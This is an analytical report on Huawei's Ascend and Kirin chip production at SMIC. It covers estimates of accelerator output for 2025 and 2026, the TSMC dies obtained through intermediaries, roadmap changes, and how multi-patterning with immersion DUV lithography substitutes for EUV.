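# Huawei's advanced chip production and how access to chipmaking equipment limits it

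## Who makes Huawei's chips and what the question is

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, designs two families of advanced logic chips through its design arm, HiSilicon. Ascend chips are accelerators, which train and run AI models, and Kirin chips are the processors in Huawei's phones. Other companies manufacture the chips, mainly Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). SMIC is China's largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. It prints circuits with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. These machines are a generation behind ASML's most advanced ones, which the Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept out of China.

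Governments care about the supply of these chips because it largely determines how much computing power China can use to train AI models and serve them to users. In testimony to the US Congress, McGuire (2025) called advanced chips the United States' largest single advantage over China in AI development.

### The designer and its factories

Before Huawei depended on SMIC, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC made its phone processors. In late 2018, only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7 nm-class processors, and TSMC made the chips for both, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a 2023 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The United States ended Huawei's access to TSMC in 2020. It had put Huawei on a trade blacklist the year before, but Huawei could still send its designs to factories outside America. The Commerce Department then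 used the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to foreign-made goods that depend on US technology. TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips because its factories rely heavily on American equipment and so fell under the rule.

Huawei then drew on stockpiled chips and bought phone processors from the American firm Qualcomm. In August 2023 it released the Mate60 Pro, whose processor SMIC made on its 7 nm-class N+2 process.

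Huawei still used TSMC chips in its products, though. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) describes a shell company that worked with Huawei and illegally obtained more than two million chips from TSMC before the trade came to light in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading accelerator of 2025, that found TSMC logic chips and South Korean memory. Anyone estimating Chinese chip output from Huawei's sales therefore has to subtract the foreign-made chips first.

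Huawei also has to share SMIC's production capacity with other chipmakers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe 7nm capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design skill. SMIC's company-wide results are little help in estimating that capacity. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reports record quarterly revenue of $3.19 billion, but the products SMIC's co-chief executive named as driving it were controllers, specialty memory and a type of chip common in power management, not accelerators.

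Other Chinese factories may add to SMIC's output. SMIC is licensing its two newest processes to a second foundry, Hua Hong, at the government's direction, according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Less is known about a group of companies reportedly tied to Huawei itself. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei acquired some factories and was helping two contract chipmakers, Pengxinwei and Pensun, build others. By May 2025, South Korean media had counted seven firms with 11 factories under Huawei's direct or indirect control, according to a DIGITIMES summary. it-daily's *China's Memory Manufacturing Push* notes that Huawei has rejected such reports.

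The factory count is a limited guide to advanced chip production because it also includes factories that make memory and simpler chips. Production of 7 nm-class chips outside SMIC would change an estimate of advanced output. *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*, from heise online, cites a report of such production in Shenzhen. If that report is right, an estimate based only on SMIC's lines is too low.

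| Company | Role |
|---|---|
| HiSilicon (China) | Huawei's design arm |
| SMIC (China) | Foundry; main Chinese maker of Huawei's logic chips |
| Hua Hong (China) | Foundry; licensee of SMIC's advanced processes |
| Pengxinwei, Pensun (China) | Contract chipmakers with reported ties to Huawei |
| SwaySure (China) | Memory maker with reported ties to Huawei |
| SiCarrier (China) | Maker of chipmaking machines with reported ties to Huawei |
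| CXMT, XMC (China) | Memory makers now expanding into the type that accelerators need |
| TSMC (Taiwan) | Foundry for Huawei until 2020, and for Nvidia |
| ASML (Netherlands) | Dominant maker of lithography machines |
| Nvidia (United States) | Designer of the accelerators against which analysts measure Ascend |

### From wafer to accelerator

Production starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across on which the factory makes many chips at once. The factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film. A lithography machine, or scanner, projects a circuit pattern onto the film, and developing the film uncovers parts of the wafer. Etching machines cut into the uncovered areas, deposition machines add thin layers of metal or insulator, and inspection tools check the result. The factory then repeats these steps, and each new pattern has to line up with the one beneath it. Engineers call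 the accuracy of this alignment overlay.

A 7 nm-class logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Some steps are much harder than others. The Kirin 9030 has fourteen layers of metal wiring above its transistors, and Ahmad and Wagner found that the lines repeat every 32.5 nm in the lowest layer and every 4,600 nm in the highest. Fedasiuk and Torres count about a dozen layers critical enough to need two to four exposures each on the machines China has. Analysts measure a factory's capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins processing each month.

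A saw then cuts the wafer into individual pieces of silicon called dies. The yield is the share of dies that work, and it falls as dies get bigger because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. A scanner can print a die of at most about 850 mm², so designers who want more silicon than that put several dies side by side. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm², and Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank them to get a tolerable yield from SMIC.

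An accelerator's logic dies do the computing, but they need memory beside them that can supply data fast enough to keep them busy. Most accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which memory makers build by stacking memory dies. In packaging, a factory mounts the logic dies and memory stacks on an interposer, usually a passive slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, and encloses everything in a package. Packaging can also fail, which wastes every good die inside. Epoch AI's model uses a five-month lag between the start of a memory wafer and the finished accelerator, so capacity that a factory adds in the autumn adds little to that year's sales.

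### Two kinds of lithography

Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer patterns. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography is the best type of lithography that China has been able to import. It uses light with a wavelength of 193 nm and passes it through a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image. ASML ships about 90 percent of these machines. Chinese factories have bought many of them legally, though export rules now cover some models.

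Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Almost every material absorbs this light, so the machine steers it with mirrors instead of lenses. It makes the light by vaporizing 50,000 droplets of tin a second with a laser. ASML is the only manufacturer. Each machine costs $150–400 million, according to the American Enterprise Institute. None has gone to China. SMIC would have received its first in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale, according to AI Frontiers.

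A factory without EUV can still make advanced chips by multi-patterning, which builds one fine layer from several coarser exposures or etch steps. CSIS points out that TSMC reached mass production of 7 nm-class chips by 2018 with no EUV machines. At that level, EUV is faster, more reliable and cheaper. SMIC was always likely to show that it could make such chips with immersion DUV, but that doesn't establish how many working chips it can make with a given set of machines.

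### What "7 nm" means

The number in a process class names a generation of manufacturing technology and does not correspond to any particular length on the chip. Until the mid-1990s, the industry named each generation after two important dimensions that were about equal, the length of a transistor's gate and half the spacing of the metal wires. The two then diverged. Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense*, a 2020 article in *IEEE Spectrum*, gives the example of the 130 nm generation, whose gates measured 70 nm. In 2011, Intel's "22 nm" transistors had 26 nm gates, and Paolo Gargini, an Intel veteran whom Moore interviewed, said the label "had by then absolutely no meaning".

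Engineers compare processes by measured spacings instead, mainly the distance between neighboring gates and between neighboring metal lines. On SMIC's N+3, the process behind the Kirin 9030, Ahmad and Wagner measured 57 nm between gates and 32.5 nm between metal lines. Moore quotes an industry roadmap that gives 48 nm and 36 nm for the 5 nm class. N+3 therefore has tighter metal spacing than a nominal 5 nm process but looser gate spacing, so people can disagree about what to call it. Before anyone had taken the chip apart, observers guessed that the process was 5 nm, 6 nm or an improved N+2. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm class.

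Transistor density is a better guide than the nanometre label. Ahmad and Wagner put N+3 at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly above the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, an older process that, unlike N+3, uses EUV. Density is still an incomplete guide to performance. The Kirin 9030 performs like flagship Android phones of three years earlier and lags further on energy efficiency, partly because of the process and partly because of Huawei's core designs. Headlines about SMIC reaching 5 nm may refer to N+3, the coming N+4 or a laboratory result, so they are of little use without a process name and a measurement.

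### Three questions and one chain

People arguing about Huawei's chips often conflate three questions: how advanced a process China can run, how many chips it can make on that process, and how soon it will reach a given process or volume.

The 7 nm class shows how long a gap there can be between making a chip and making enough of it. SMIC was selling 7 nm-class chips by July 2022, but these were for cryptocurrency mining and were easier to make than a phone processor because they lack dense blocks of on-chip memory. The phone processor followed in August 2023. Its sale in a phone showed that the process worked, but not how many wafers SMIC could run or how many dies it discarded. Chinese state media nonetheless took it as proof that sanctions had failed. Three years later, Liang and Li were still describing a shortage of 7 nm-class capacity.

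Each question also needs different evidence. Examining one chip under an electron microscope can show how advanced a process is. Estimating quantity requires counts of machines, wafers and shipments, most of which companies keep secret, and dates come from forecasts. Export controls also affect each answer differently. The ban on EUV mainly limits how advanced a process SMIC can run, while limits on further immersion machines, spare parts and servicing (the maintenance, calibration and engineer support that keep installed machines working) mainly limit how many chips it can make. Moving the same scanners to a more advanced process also reduces the number of wafers SMIC gets from them, because finer multi-patterning uses more machine time per wafer.

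An estimate of quantity follows a chain from machines to wafers, from wafers to working dies, and from working dies to finished accelerators. In arithmetic:

*wafers = exposures the scanners can make ÷ exposures each wafer needs*

*working dies = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield*

*accelerators = working dies ÷ dies per accelerator × packaging yield*

In an invented example, a factory processes 1,000 wafers with 100 dies on each. Half the dies work, each accelerator needs two, and 90 percent of packages succeed, so the factory produces 22,500 accelerators. If the die yield were half as high, the same machines would produce 11,250. Because these factors multiply, modest disagreements about each one compound, and two careful analysts can reach estimates that differ several-fold.

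Memory supply also limits the last step. If there is only enough memory for 10,000 accelerators, the factory can finish only 10,000, and the remaining logic dies have to wait. Analysts disagree about what limits production most. The American Enterprise Institute paper calls logic fabrication the most consequential bottleneck and the hardest for China to replicate, whereas Epoch AI concludes that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is what limits Huawei in 2026. Both can be right, because the first claim is about what is hardest to build up over years and the second is about what is scarcest now.

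Estimates of Huawei's output also depend on which stage of production they count. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would produce 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while Epoch AI later estimated 800,000 Ascend units for that year. Epoch AI's figure includes accelerators that Huawei assembled from stockpiled foreign dies and memory, which may account for part of the gap. A count of SMIC's advanced wafers would also include those used for Kirin phone processors and other companies' designs, and only the share that Huawei allocates to Ascend can become accelerators.

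## What Huawei has made so far and what it plans

Huawei does not publish how many chips it sells or which factories made them, so analysts work this out from teardowns, testimony, leaks and the company's speeches. They also have to trace which models contain logic dies from TSMC.

### Phone chips and accelerators

Two phone processors mark SMIC's progress. The Kirin 9000S, an N+2 chip, went on sale in the Mate60 Pro in August 2023, and the Kirin 9030 followed a little over two years later, in late 2025.

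Phone processors are small, but Huawei needs many of them. The Kirin 9020, a model that came between the two, has an area of 137 mm² according to Epoch AI, so the logic dies in one Ascend 910C take up about as much silicon as ten of these processors. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, expected Huawei to ship 653,000 910Cs in 2025. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones, and 20 million processors the size of the Kirin 9020 would need about three times as much silicon as all those 910Cs.

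That fits another observation by Patel and colleagues, that SMIC gave Ascend a fairly small share of its capacity because phone chips made better business sense. They thought Huawei could easily cut back on phone chips, since other Chinese phone makers can still buy theirs from TSMC. Huawei has kept making phone chips, and its executive Yu Chengdong has acknowledged that China's advanced capacity cannot meet demand for both phone chips and AI chips, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

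Both SMIC and TSMC made dies for Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C accelerators, and the model number doesn't show which of them made a given die. The 910B made up most of Huawei's accelerator output in 2024. The 910C combines two 910B chips in one package and entered mass production in the first quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025).

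The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same logic dies but different memory. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory and mainly suits processing users' prompts. The 950DT has the faster memory that training and text generation need. According to Epoch AI, SMIC makes the logic dies for both on its N+3 process. The 950 cannot use dies of the old 910 design, so Huawei cannot build it from its stock of TSMC dies. Sales of the 950 should therefore track Chinese logic production much more closely than sales of the 910C did, unless Huawei has found a new route to TSMC. Patel and colleagues suspected in 2025 that Huawei was still using shell companies to have TSMC make network switches and server processors.

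| Chip | Date | Origin of logic dies |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9000S (phone) | On sale August 2023 | SMIC, N+2 |
| Ascend 910B | Most of Huawei's 2024 accelerators | SMIC and TSMC |
| Ascend 910C | Mass production from early 2025 | SMIC and TSMC |
| Kirin 9030 (phone) | On sale late 2025 | SMIC, N+3 |
| Ascend 950PR | Mass production from early 2026 | SMIC, N+3 |
| Ascend 950DT | Volume supply due around the end of 2026 | SMIC, N+3 |

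### The dies from TSMC

Epoch AI identifies Sophgo as the intermediary that obtained the TSMC dies and puts its purchases at roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers in 2024. AI Frontiers estimates that Sophgo obtained more than two million dies, while Patel and colleagues estimate more than 2.9 million. Both figures are minimums, so they don't strictly conflict, but the difference between them is enough for 450,000 910Cs.

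Shipment figures can be used to estimate how much of Huawei's output this stock could cover. Patel and colleagues put total shipments at 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and expected 805,000 in 2025, including the 653,000 910Cs. Each 910B has one die and each 910C has two, so the 2025 shipments would contain about 1.46 million dies. The 2024 shipments contained between 0.5 and 0.76 million, depending on how many were 910Cs. If one package in five fails, as Epoch AI assumes, the two years together would have used between 2.5 and 2.8 million dies.

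So if nearly all of the 2.9 million dies worked, TSMC's dies could in theory have supplied every Ascend that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. They almost certainly did not, since SMIC was also making Ascend dies then and Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stock to last into 2026. But the shipments in those years imply only a very low minimum for SMIC's own production.

### Why estimates for 2025 differ fourfold

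The low figure for 2025 comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, who testified to a House subcommittee on June 12, 2025. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him as saying that Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) words this more loosely, saying Huawei can make "just 200,000" chips, which makes the upper limit read more like a forecast.

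Epoch AI's 800,000 includes accelerators with foreign parts, so both figures could be right if Kessler meant only what China could make by itself. His phrase "production capacity" could mean that, but he didn't say so explicitly. The quoted testimony doesn't mention TSMC's dies, and he added that most or all of the output would go to companies in China, which sounds more like a count of finished accelerators than of Chinese-made dies.

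Analysts also disagree about domestic capacity, whichever definitions they use. Patel and colleagues called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark" and argued that SMIC alone could make far more. They expected it to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, though many of the dies would sit unused for lack of memory. Elsewhere in the article, they calculated that Huawei could have finished 1.175 million Ascends that year if memory had not been a limit. These two estimates are hard to reconcile, but both are several times Kessler's.

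About 800,000 is the better estimate of how many accelerators Huawei added in 2025. Detailed analyses by SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI both arrive at it, though they are not fully independent because Epoch AI uses some of SemiAnalysis's data on memory. How many Huawei could have built without foreign dies is much less certain. Kessler's figure of 200,000 may be a fair estimate of that, but Kessler didn't show how it was calculated, and the unit counts can't be used to test it because they include too many accelerators made with TSMC dies.

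### Targets for 2026

Reports of Huawei's plans for 2026 give some figures in chips and others in dies. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported a plan for about 600,000 910Cs and as many as 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend line. Epoch AI cites two other reports. Tom's Hardware reported a plan to ship 750,000 950PRs, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in all. The 910C and both versions of the 950 have two logic dies each, so all four figures can be expressed in dies.

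| Reported figure for 2026 | What it counts | Logic dies needed, before packaging losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 million, whole Ascend line | Dies | 1.6 million |
| 600,000 Ascend 910Cs | Accelerators | 1.2 million |
| 750,000 Ascend 950PRs | Accelerators | 1.5 million |
| 1.5 million, whole Ascend line | Accelerators | 3 million |

The two totals differ by nearly a factor of two, although they look almost the same. At two dies per accelerator, 1.6 million dies make at most 800,000 accelerators, about as many as Huawei shipped in 2025. Adding the four figures would also count some chips twice, because the totals already include the 910Cs and 950PRs.

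Dies also differ in size. A 950 die has about 60 percent of the area of a 910C die, so more of them fit on a wafer. With Epoch AI's mix of models, 1.5 million accelerators would need between a third and a half more silicon than Bloomberg's 1.6 million dies, depending on how many of Bloomberg's dies were for the 950. The number of accelerators can therefore double with a much smaller increase in wafers.

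Forecasts of Huawei's 2026 production have risen sharply in a year. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025. They thought it would have enough domestic memory for only 250,000 to 300,000 of its 910C chips and could not reach a million accelerators without more memory from abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate a year later was 1.5 million. Most of the difference comes from the 950PR, which doesn't use the scarce type of memory. Patel and colleagues had considered such a chip but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models. Epoch AI also allows for more leftover and smuggled foreign memory.

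Epoch AI's total consists of 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs. Epoch AI notes that this is close to the *Wall Street Journal*'s figure, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the 950PR number, half of the total, is a target taken directly from Huawei's reported plan. If Huawei misses that target, the estimate will be wrong by the same amount.

Some of Huawei's remarks suggest that 1.5 million is on the high side. In September 2026 Eric Xu, one of the company's rotating chairmen, said the number of 950PRs on the market was still not large and systems built on the 950DT were still in testing. He expected volume supply of those systems at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to 虎嗅网's *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026). If hardly any 950DTs reach customers before January, Epoch AI's total falls to about 1.2 million even if Huawei hits its other numbers.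 But "not large" is vague, and Xu may have been comparing supply with demand far beyond what Huawei can meet.

### The roadmap and its revision

Huawei announced its current series of accelerators in September 2025 at Huawei Connect, its annual conference in Shanghai. Xu promised the 950PR for the first quarter of 2026, the 950DT for late 2026, the 960 for late 2027 and the 970 for late 2028, as Caixin Global (2025) reported. At the next conference, on September 17, 2026, his fellow rotating chairman David Wang brought the 960's launch forward. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) gives the new dates as the first quarter of 2027 for the 960DT and the third quarter for the 960PR. Some accounts call the 960PR the 960R, but Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026) explains that they are the same product.

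| Accelerator | Date promised in September 2025 | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | First quarter of 2026 | On sale, in modest volume |
| 950DT | Fourth quarter of 2026 | In testing; volume around the turn of the year |
| 960DT | Fourth quarter of 2027 | First quarter of 2027 |
| 960PR | Fourth quarter of 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| 970 | Fourth quarter of 2028 | 2028 |
| 980 | No date | 2029 |

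Huawei's record of meeting this roadmap is short but decent. Epoch AI reports that the 950PR entered mass production in the first quarter of 2026, as promised. The 950DT could still meet its date, though perhaps only just. The 960DT will be three quarters ahead of the original plan if Huawei meets the new date. 董 (2026) points out in *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布* that the 2025 roadmap gave a single date for the whole 960 series. Huawei has therefore split the series as well as speeding it up.

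The new dates may mean only that Huawei's designers are ahead of schedule, not that Chinese factories are. According to Epoch AI, the 960 uses the same N+3 process as the 950, so Huawei can launch it without waiting for SMIC to get a new process working. The 970 probably needs N+4, and its date has not moved forward.

Releasing the 960 earlier also doesn't increase SMIC's wafer output. Huawei says the 960 will have about twice the computing power of the 950. Epoch AI expects most of the gains over the next two generations to come from larger dies, more dies in each package, or both. If a 960 needs twice the silicon of a 950, the same number of wafers will produce half as many accelerators. Huawei could then ship fewer accelerators in 2027 while the total computing power it ships stays level. Stacking logic dies on top of each other is not due to reach the Ascend line until 2030.

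Huawei can launch a product, by presenting it or selling the first units, well before customers can buy it in quantity. Xu still described the 950PR's volume as small six months or more after the chip entered mass production. Similarly, Huawei intends to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, but the large linked systems it designed the chip for go on sale in the third quarter with air cooling and in the fourth with liquid cooling, according to 董. A forecast that counts large numbers of 960s from January 2027 would be at least half a year too early.

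Those linked systems, which Huawei calls supernodes or SuperPoDs, have also shrunk since Huawei announced them. In 2025 it planned a full 950 system with 8,192 accelerators for the fourth quarter of 2026, but the working machine it exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024. It first planned 15,488 for the 960 system and now offers 4,096. 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026) reports that experts see the cut as a sign of shortages in production capacity and memory. They may be right, but the evidence is thin. Huawei could have made the systems smaller just because very large ones are hard to network and keep running, and it can still sell the same number of accelerators by selling more systems.

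### Supply and demand

Huawei now says openly that it supplies as many accelerators as it can produce and still falls far short of Chinese demand. Xu told reporters that the company therefore has no general plan to expand abroad. He urged suppliers to add capacity faster. Asked which production steps were the bottleneck, he did not single one out. He compared China's shortage to the worldwide one and predicted that global supply and demand would balance in about 2029, with China perhaps a little later.

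Rising prices support Xu's claim of short supply, though a company has its own reasons to make such a claim. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent and told customers that components were scarce. 虎嗅网 cites a Reuters report of a smaller rise, 20 to 50 percent in two months, with the 950PR going from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000. Liang's *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026) reported in August that none of the older 910C chips were left to buy.

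The shortage alone does not show what is limiting Huawei. 虎嗅网 attributes the price increases mainly to the cost of high-bandwidth memory, while Yu's remark about phones and AI chips suggests a shortage of capacity to make logic chips. Patel and colleagues had forecast that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025. If Yu is right, that forecast was too optimistic, or demand grew faster than they expected.

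Xu also said that, based on the figures Huawei can gather, Ascend has probably overtaken Nvidia in China. This is weak evidence of high output, because Nvidia now sells so little there that Huawei could pass it without increasing production. The US government has allowed Nvidia to export some H200 accelerators to China since February 2026, but those shipments brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter to July.

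### What customers have installed

Counts of installed systems help check the production estimates, since an accelerator in a data center must have been made some months earlier. Huawei says customers have deployed more than 1,000 supernodes based on the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). 董 gives the same number for the 950, but this looks like a mistake, since Xu also spoke of more than a thousand 910C systems.

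A full-sized 910C system has 384 accelerators, so a thousand of them would contain 384,000. The true number could be lower, because Wang didn't break down the shipments by size. A total of 384,000 is well below the 653,000 910Cs that Patel and colleagues expected for 2025 alone. It would be harder to reconcile with total production of 200,000 Ascends in 2025, because Huawei would then have had to build another 184,000 by September 2026 just to fill these systems, and it also sells accelerators outside them. The deployments therefore support the higher estimate of finished accelerators, though they don't show who made the dies.

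The largest single sites are small compared with these totals. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite images and public documents to estimate that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computing equipment. The campus is one of the largest AI sites in China, but it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

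With 286 megawatts, the campus could run about 190,000 accelerators if each one draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of servers and networking. That is around 8 percent of the 2.3 million Ascends that Epoch AI estimates for 2025 and 2026 together. Most of Huawei's output must be somewhere else, which is plausible given that Wang counted more than 370 customers for supernodes alone. The number at the campus may be even lower, because 286 megawatts is an upper limit on power and satellite images can't show how many racks are full.

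The AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer 950DT chips at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That would be half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Most of them will probably arrive in 2027, because the data center is unfinished and volume supply is only just beginning. The plan is therefore better evidence of demand than of production. DeepSeek already uses some 950s, and in December 2026 it said that they were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported. Live traffic shows that the chips work in a commercial service, but a few thousand of them could be enough to handle it.

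## How older lithography machines print advanced chips

The closest lines on SMIC's newest chips are less than half as far apart as the closest lines an immersion DUV scanner can print in one exposure. SMIC therefore relies on multi-patterning for its finest layers, and each extra step takes machine time, delays the wafer and ruins some dies.

### The resolution limit

Engineers estimate the finest pattern a scanner can print with a short formula:

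*smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture*

The pitch is the distance at which parallel lines repeat, and half of it, the half-pitch, is roughly the width of one line. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens (in EUV, the set of mirrors) can focus on the wafer. It cannot exceed 1 in air, but immersion scanners reach 1.35 because they focus light through water, which has a higher refractive index. The factor k₁ covers everything else, including the light source, the mask that carries the circuit pattern and the light-sensitive film. For repeating lines printed in a single exposure, k₁ cannot physically go below 0.25. Factories need some margin, so 0.28 is a reasonable working value for immersion DUV.

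Immersion DUV can therefore print a half-pitch of 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or 40 nm, so its lines repeat every 80 nm. Even at the theoretical minimum k₁, they would repeat every 71 nm. With the same k₁ of 0.28, EUV gets a half-pitch of 0.28 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33, or 11.5 nm, and lines every 23 nm. In practice EUV needs a larger k₁, partly because each exposure delivers relatively few photons, which makes the lines ragged. At a k₁ of 0.4, the lines would repeat every 33 nm, which is still about as fine as anything on SMIC's N+3 process.

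| Feature on N+3 | Repeats every | Patterning needed with immersion DUV |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | About 32 nm | Quadruple |
| Lowest metal layer | 32.5 nm | Quadruple |
| Second metal layer | 38 nm | Double |
| Third metal layer | 40 nm | Double |
| Fourth metal layer | 44 nm | Double |
| Transistor gates | 57 nm | Double |
| Fifth to seventh metal layers | 80–82 nm | Single exposure |

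These spacings come from Ahmad and Wagner's teardown of the Kirin 9030. Ahmad and Wagner inferred the method for the fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors, and for the three lowest metal layers. The entries for the gates and the fourth metal layer follow from the formula.

On SMIC's older N+2 process, the lowest metal lines repeat every 40 nm, which double patterning can only just print. In the industry roadmap's nominal 5 nm class, they repeat every 36 nm. That is almost exactly half the theoretical minimum for one exposure, which leaves double patterning too little margin for production. Moving from the 7 nm class toward the 5 nm class without EUV therefore requires quadruple patterning on more layers.

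### From one exposure to four lines

The most direct way past the limit is to split one pattern between two masks. To make lines every 40 nm, the factory first prints every other line, 80 nm apart, and etches them into a temporary layer. It then coats the wafer with fresh film and prints the lines in between. A final etch transfers both sets into the material underneath. A factory can split a pattern among three or four masks in the same way.

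This method depends heavily on overlay, because the scanner has to place the second set of lines exactly between the first. Suppose the lines and gaps should both be 20 nm wide. If the second exposure lands 4 nm off, the gaps alternate between 16 and 24 nm. Wires on either side of a narrow gap interfere with each other more and are more likely to short-circuit.

Self-aligned double patterning avoids this problem by getting two lines from one exposure:

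1. The scanner prints temporary ridges, called mandrels, 80 nm apart.
2. A deposition machine covers them with a thin, even film.
3. An etching machine removes the film from the horizontal surfaces, which leaves a thin wall, or spacer, on each side of every mandrel.
4. The factory removes the mandrels, and the spacers remain, 40 nm apart.
5. Another etch uses the spacers as a stencil and cuts their pattern into the layer below.

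For quadruple patterning, the factory uses those spacers as new mandrels and repeats the process, which halves the distance again. Ahmad and Wagner concluded that SMIC makes the fins on N+3 this way, starting with mandrels 128 nm apart and finishing with fins 32 nm apart. In principle, quadruple patterning could turn lines 80 nm apart into lines 20 nm apart. The practical limit on what SMIC can print therefore comes from errors and costs rather than the resolution formula.

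Spacers also introduce errors. If the mandrels are slightly too wide or the film is slightly too thick, the gaps between the final lines become uneven, and the second round of spacers makes them more uneven. In N+3's lowest metal layer, the line widths alternate between 21.5 and 24 nm, which Ahmad and Wagner found consistent with quadruple patterning.

Overlay error matters again when the factory turns the lines into a circuit. Spacers form long parallel lines, so the factory has to cut them into segments with further exposures, and each cut must hit its own line and miss the neighbors. The vertical connections between layers must also land on the right lines. In N+3's lowest metal layer, the gaps are about 8 to 11 nm wide, so an error of a few nanometers uses up much of the margin.

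Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, judged that ASML's older 1980i series of immersion scanners had good enough overlay for a 5 nm-class process with acceptable yields. They thought such a process could exceed 130 million transistors per square millimeter, and they expected a chip made on it in 2025 or 2026 if export rules stayed the same. The N+3 chip arrived on that schedule, but with a density of 113 million transistors per square millimeter. They were right that SMIC could go beyond N+2 but overestimated the density it would reach by then, although the export rules did tighten in the meantime.

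### What the extra steps cost

Every extra exposure takes scanner time. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese factories need one and a half to two times as many immersion-scanner hours per wafer as TSMC needs with EUV. A rough calculation from the institute's own step count gives a smaller increase. Doubling 12 of the 80 lithography steps adds 12 exposures and quadrupling them adds 36, which raises the total by 15 to 45 percent. But many of the 80 steps can run on older, simpler machines. Patel and colleagues counted more than 60 lithography layers in SMIC's 7 nm-class process in 2023 and considered only about 40 of them critical. Adding 12 to 36 exposures to those 40 is an increase of 30 to 90 percent, which is closer to the institute's estimate.

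Spacers shift much of the extra work from scanners to other machines. Quadruple patterning with spacers needs one exposure for the lines and any exposures the cuts require, plus several more rounds of deposition, etching, cleaning and measurement. A factory with plenty of scanners can therefore still run short of etching or inspection capacity.

The extra steps also lengthen cycle time, the time from blank wafer to finished chip. As an illustration, if each added exposure took one day, including coating, etching and waiting, 12 to 36 of them would add about two to five weeks. There is no reliable public figure for SMIC's cycle time to compare with TSMC's.

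Small losses at each step also add up. If each of 30 extra steps ruined 0.5 percent of the dies, the factory would lose 14 percent of them.

Published estimates of the cost of making advanced chips without EUV differ, partly because they measure different things. In 2023 Patel and colleagues estimated that making 5 nm-class chips this way would raise the cost of lithography by 55 to 60 percent. Lithography was about 30 percent of the cost of processing a wafer, so each wafer would cost about 20 percent more to process. They noted that lower yields would push the figure higher.

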